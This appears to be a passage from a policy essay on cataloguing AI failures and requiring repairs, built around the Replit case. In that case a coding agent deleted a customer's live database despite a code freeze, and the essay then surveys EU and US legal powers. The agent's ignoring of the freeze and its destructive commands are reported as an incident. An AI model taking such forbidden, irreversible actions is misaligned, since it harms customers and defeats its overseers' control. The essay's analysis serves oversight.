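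On July 20, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. In a post that NDTV reproduced, Masad promised a refund and a postmortem, and said Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from live ones. The company also worked on better rollbacks and a "planning-only" mode in which the agent can't change the code. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad indicated that a code freeze would hold in future.

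A catalog entry might look like this. No authority has issued it, and the measures and deadlines are illustrative.

| Field | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Failure mode | A coding agent with write access to live data destroys it, despite an instruction to change nothing |
| Evidence | The user's posts from July 18, 2025; the chief executive's confirmation on July 20 |
| Harm | Live data deleted and later recovered; disruption to the user's business |
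| Not established | Why the agent ignored the freeze, and how often this happens |
| Responsible party | Replit; other makers of coding agents, if their products have the same fault |
| Required measure | Block agents from changing live data by default; enforce a freeze through permissions; keep backups the agent can't reach |
| Deadline | 3 days to block access, 30 days for the rest |
| Proof of repair | An independent tester, using the agent's own account, tries and fails to change live data during a freeze, then restores a deleted test database from backup |

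The entry names Replit because Replit could have prevented the deletion without knowing why the model ignored an instruction. Kumar and colleagues note in their registry, which lists the case as AIR-2025-0061, that the agent had issued several consequential commands without approval for each one. A database that blocks those commands protects the customer regardless of why the agent issues them. If investigators later found the same behavior in several products built on one model, the model's developer could get an entry too.

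NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and models, opposes giving CVE numbers to most model behavior. It argues that many apparent vulnerabilities are normal model outputs exploited in unsafe applications, and that a new number adds little if it only identifies an attack that works on every model. NVIDIA has an interest in keeping models off such lists, but its argument is sound for a case like Replit's, where the useful entry describes an unsafe application. The argument is less convincing when one model fails much more often than others in the same application, because customers could then protect themselves by switching models.

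Other toolmakers also need to hear about the entry. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centers that would send each report to everyone who subscribes to its tags. Meta, for example, would receive reports tagged with its Llama 3.3 model. A tag for coding agents with access to live data would have alerted Replit's competitors.

### What counts as a repair

Software flaws are usually fixed with an update, but AI failures can be addressed with at least six kinds of measures, which different companies control.

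| Measure | What it changes | Who can usually take it |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | How the model tends to behave | The developer |
| Filters | Which requests, answers or actions get through | The developer or the deploying business |
| Narrower permissions | What the agent can reach | The deploying business |
| Rollback | Which version of the model runs | The developer; the deploying business if the older version is still on offer |
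| Limits on use | Who may use the system, and for what | Both |
| Withdrawal | Whether the system is available at all | The developer for a model it hosts; the deploying business for its own product |

In the Replit case, the deploying business is Replit, which offered the agent to customers. Customers who connect an agent to their own databases also control some of the permissions.

Retraining addresses the model's behavior most directly, but proving its effect can take hundreds of thousands of test sessions. The agent in the earlier example deletes 100 databases a day across a million sessions. Retraining that cuts the rate tenfold would leave 10 deletions a day. If Replit instead blocks write access by default, customers switch it back on in 2 percent of sessions, and those sessions fail at the old rate, two deletions a day would remain. Doing both would leave one deletion every five days.

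A tester can check the block with a few dozen attempts, since a correctly configured database refuses a forbidden command every time. When a permission can contain a failure, a regulator should therefore require the permission change first and treat retraining as a slower, second repair. Permissions can't contain some failures, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, and the options there are retraining, filters and limits on use.

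"Rollback" can also mean restoring a customer's data, which undoes damage but doesn't prevent another deletion. According to Replit documentation quoted by The Stack, a rollback affects the entire development environment, including database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI. A customer who restores everything at once might erase evidence of what went wrong, so an entry should tell customers to copy the logs first.

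In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible. A recital, an introductory passage that explains the law but isn't binding by itself, gives an unusually concrete list of possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. If people get around the safeguards, the provider should take reasonable corrective measures. This resembles a duty to mitigate that begins with an observed failure, but a catalog listing doesn't trigger it, and it doesn't cover other kinds of harm, such as a deleted database.

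### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Under the same recital, which mentions open-source releases, what is reasonable depends on how a provider released its system. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can stop offering the file, warn users and publish a corrected version, but it can't delete or update the copies or find out who has them. Cruise, by contrast, knew where every car in its recall was.

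A recall order could still stop the developer of an open-weight model from distributing it, and regulators could pursue companies that host it if the law gave them power over those companies. The order would not affect a copy on a criminal's own computer.

The Replit repair, blocking the coding agent from live data, doesn't require recalling the model. A business that runs a coding agent on a downloaded model can block the agent this way even if the model's developer has gone out of business. For open-weight models, a duty to mitigate therefore has to rest largely on the businesses that deploy them.

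### Three designs compared

| | Listing sets a deadline | Listing opens an inquiry | Listing adds a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Every business offering or running a product with the listed fault | The named company, which must answer questions and later obey any order | Developers of later models and makers of later agents |
| Who decides | The catalog office | A regulator, after hearing the company | The office that writes the test and sets the pass mark |
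| Proof of repair | A check that the required measure is in place | The company's evidence, plus the regulator's own tests | A passing score |
| Appeal | A fast review of the entry, while temporary measures stay in force | Objections before an order, a court afterwards | A challenge to the test's accuracy or pass mark |
| Closing the entry | Each company closes its own case once a tester confirms the repair | The regulator closes the case, and can reopen it | The office retires the test when it no longer serves a purpose |

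#### A deadline for Replit

If the office had listed the failure on July 21, 2025, the day after Masad confirmed it, Replit would have had until July 24 to block its agent from live data and until August 20 to finish the other measures. The listing would have changed little at Replit, which had already started separating databases. But an independent tester would have checked the separation, and customers wouldn't have had to rely on a post by the chief executive.

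The larger effect would have been on other companies, because every maker of coding agents would have had to check its own product for the same fault by the same date. The PocketOS deletion, which came to light about nine months later, involved a different tool, Cursor. A default block might have prevented it, depending on how that agent got its access.

A general deadline also burdens companies whose customers want an agent to change live data. The entry could let customers approve each change, or turn off the block after a clear warning. Replit and its competitors could ask for a review on the grounds that the event didn't happen, that their product lacks the fault, or that another measure works as well.

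This design works only if companies can respond quickly. If only retraining could fix a fault, a three-day deadline would in practice be an order to withdraw the product. Short deadlines therefore suit containment, such as cutting off access, much better than changes to a model.

#### An inquiry into Replit

A regulator with the power to investigate would ask Replit for the session log, the agent's permissions, the postmortem that Masad promised and, most importantly, a count of similar deletions. If Lemkin was the only customer affected and the separation worked, the regulator could close the case within weeks. If a hundred customers had lost data, it could order Replit to notify them, suspend the agent's write access and pay for an outside test.

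An inquiry can establish who is at fault before anyone has to pay for a repair, so it suits cases where the developer, toolmaker and customer blame one another. But inquiries can be slow. NHTSA's inquiry into Cruise's hard braking took 20 months, and several generations of coding agents could be released and replaced in that time. The regulator would need the power to impose temporary measures, with an early hearing for the company.

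Replit's competitors would have no duty under such an inquiry unless the regulator opened cases against them too. The prospect of an expensive order would also discourage companies from reporting their own failures.

#### A test based on the Replit case

In the test, an agent would get a long coding task in a copy of a real company's systems. Testers would declare a freeze partway through and record whether the live database changes. Kumar and colleagues say testers would have to vary the workload, the system's state, the permissions and the recovery options to cover failures that involve no attacker. Some runs might use two databases with similar names, and others a backup that fails to load.

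Suppose a model passes if it makes no deletions in 30,000 runs. At $2 per run, that test would cost $60,000. If the catalog grew to 200 entries, each with a similar test, testing one model would cost $12 million.

A long list also makes good models more likely to fail by chance. A model with a 99 percent chance of passing each of 200 independent tests has only a 13 percent chance of passing them all. Allowing one retry per test raises this to 98 percent. But retries also help bad models, raising a 5 percent chance of passing a particular test to nearly 10 percent. The office would need to keep the list short, combine related entries, and retire tests that are no longer informative.

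A developer could appeal a result by showing that the test environment was broken or that the test had counted a harmless action as a deletion. This design would not protect people using models already on the market. It would also miss risks that become apparent only after release, as Gailmard and colleagues warn. A model that passed could still delete a database if a toolmaker gave it more access than it had in the test, so the makers of finished agents would have to run the test as well.

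### The European Commission's powers over models

Europe has the strongest existing powers to order repairs, and they resemble the inquiry design. The AI Act divides these powers between national authorities, which enforce the rules on AI systems, and the European Commission, which enforces those on general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

If a developer's documents are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate its model to check whether the developer is obeying the Act. The Office may also evaluate one of the most powerful models to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, in particular after a warning from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

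The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) then set detailed rules in July 2026. Access can include the model's weights and the systems that host it, and can match that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. It can fine a developer that refuses access, whereas METR and Transluce have to negotiate for access at American companies.

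Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may then request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the Act's basic duties for general-purpose models
- mitigation, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a developer offers its own repairs during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make those commitments binding.

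In an emergency, the implementing rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage and evidence, on first examination, that the developer has broken the Act. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the requested measures prove ineffective. A listing-based duty should likewise allow a case to be reopened when a repair fails.

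These provisions are all law, but none of them mentions a catalog of failures. It is reasonable to infer that a confirmed entry could supply evidence for a warning from the scientific panel or help justify an evaluation.

### Orders against AI systems

If a national authority finds that a finished AI product endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights and doesn't comply with the Act, it must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall the product. The company gets at most 15 working days, according to the European Commission's *Article 79*. If the company does too little, the authority must take provisional measures, such as banning the product from the national market. Those measures count as justified if neither another national authority nor the Commission objects within three months.

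The Act also directly requires companies that provide high-risk systems to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if they have reason to think it breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 20*. This duty starts on December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for another, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. *Article 82* lets an authority require measures even for a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. This power is especially relevant to a catalog because a confirmed failure may show a danger that the rules didn't anticipate.

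### American law

No comparable American power covers general-purpose models. The KEV deadlines come closest to a listing-based duty, but CISA (2026) set them only for federal agencies. A similar directive on AI failures could at most make agencies restrict the AI agents they use. Agencies could also write the required measures into their contracts, so that a company like Replit would have to make the repair for its government customers. CISA's current authority may not cover AI failures that involve no attacker, so Congress might have to extend it.

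The state laws require reports but not repairs. As Ziosi describes, California's SB 53 leaves frontier developers to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. A promise in that framework to fix confirmed failures would therefore be enforceable, but the developer decides what to promise. GovAI wants the law to require repair plans, with follow-up.

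The federal government has used another power once. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a company that it needs an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, after the company had added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. The case shows that the government can take a frontier model off the market within a day, but the power concerns foreign access and national security, so it is poorly suited to most product failures.

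### Could any of these laws have required the Replit repair?

The middle column of the table gives the law, and the right-hand column is inference.

| Source of power | What it allows or requires | Applied to the Replit deletion |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model and request repairs | Reaches the model's developer, not a company that only builds a tool on the model; one lost database is probably not a systemic risk |
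| AI Act, Article 79 | National authorities can order fixes to noncompliant systems that endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Lost business data probably doesn't qualify |
| AI Act, Articles 20 and 82 | Companies must fix high-risk systems | A general coding agent is probably not high-risk |
| CISA directive | Agencies must fix listed software flaws | Could bind only an agency using the agent, and only if CISA could list such a failure |
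| State frontier laws | Developers must report critical safety incidents | No duty to report or repair |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department can require a license for foreign access | No foreign-access or national-security issue |

None of these powers clearly covers a coding agent that deletes a customer's data, although the failure is easy to confirm and contain. Lemkin might have had a contract claim, but it would have compensated one customer without making other companies check their products. A binding catalog for failures like this one would need new legislation, even in Europe.

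### Objections to a binding list

Companies may repair only what the test measures. For example, Replit could have blocked the command that deletes a whole table but left the agent free to empty the table row by row. An entry should specify the required outcome, such as live data staying unchanged, and testers should try ways of causing the failure that the company hasn't seen. This works well for permissions but less well for faults inside a model. Bieringer and colleagues write that defenses for large models often lead to an arms race, in which attackers keep finding inputs that the latest defense misses. Proof that such a fault has been repaired should therefore expire after a few months or whenever the model changes.

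Publishing a failure can also help attackers. The Replit entry would give them little, since nobody attacked the agent, but an entry on hidden instructions in emails might show thieves what to try. Software companies usually delay publication until there is a fix. Bieringer and colleagues warn that some AI weaknesses may have no fix, so an office that waited for one might never publish. They suggest collecting harmful inputs and releasing them in batches, which gives companies time to adapt. A catalog could publish the failure mode and the containment measure immediately and give the exact inputs only to companies that need them for testing. Some of those inputs would probably leak, but withholding the whole entry would leave customers unable to protect themselves from an attack that criminals already use.

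Small companies would find these duties harder to bear than large ones. A $12 million set of tests is a minor expense for a company with billions in revenue but could ruin a startup. The EU's maximum fine is also heavier for small developers. For one with €100 million in revenue, the €15 million maximum is 15 percent of revenue, not 3, although the Commission must set fines in proportion. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by having a public office build and run the tests, and by requiring only those that match what a product can do. A tool with no access to databases doesn't need the Replit test. But a small company whose agent deletes live data does as much harm to each customer as a large one, so it should get help with the repair, not an exemption. Of the three designs, deadlines for simple permission changes are the fairest to small companies, because those changes cost little.

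The developer may also withdraw the model before the deadline. If an entry named only one version, a developer could escape the duty by releasing a model with the same fault under a new name. The entry should therefore stay open for successors until they pass the relevant check. Kumar and colleagues never reassign an identifier in their registry, and an official catalog would need the same rule to link old evidence to new products. The duty in the Replit case applies to the product, so replacing the model wouldn't end it. A block on live data would also keep working whichever model Replit used.

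### Due process

A government can abuse the power to order repairs, or use it carelessly. The best recent evidence is the June order that put export controls on Anthropic's latest models. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had been reckless in responding to problems with its latest release. But the government had not published the order when Just Security analyzed it in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. S&P Global (2026) reported that a Commerce Department undersecretary later told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required.

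Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system" and suggested that a long feud between the administration and Anthropic caused it. That motive is speculation, but outsiders who can't read an order have no good way to tell a justified emergency measure from a punishment. The conditions for lifting the order were also vague. According to DW, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks, and it would be hard to say when a company had finished doing that.

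The government's rules for releasing new models have the same weakness. The administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework in early August 2026 but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. If officials added tests for past failures to an unpublished framework, a developer could fail one without being able to challenge it in public.

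European law gives developers more protection. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must share its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let the developer see its file. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Model developers also have the general procedural rights that EU product law gives other companies, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These steps take time, which is tolerable if temporary measures protect the public.

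A catalog with deadlines of a few days couldn't offer a full hearing before every listing. It could publish its standard of proof, give the company a day or two to point out factual errors, and let an independent panel review the entry within weeks. Temporary measures would lapse unless the office renewed them and gave its reasons. The more a measure burdens the company, the earlier the hearing should be, so an order to withdraw a model would need a hearing beforehand except in an emergency.

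Even an entry that correctly identifies a failure can get important details wrong. The OECD's machine-written explanation of the Replit case refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back. In a news monitor that is a minor mistake, but in a legal catalog it could increase a penalty or drive away customers. Replit should be able to get the wording corrected within days, while the block on live data stays in force.
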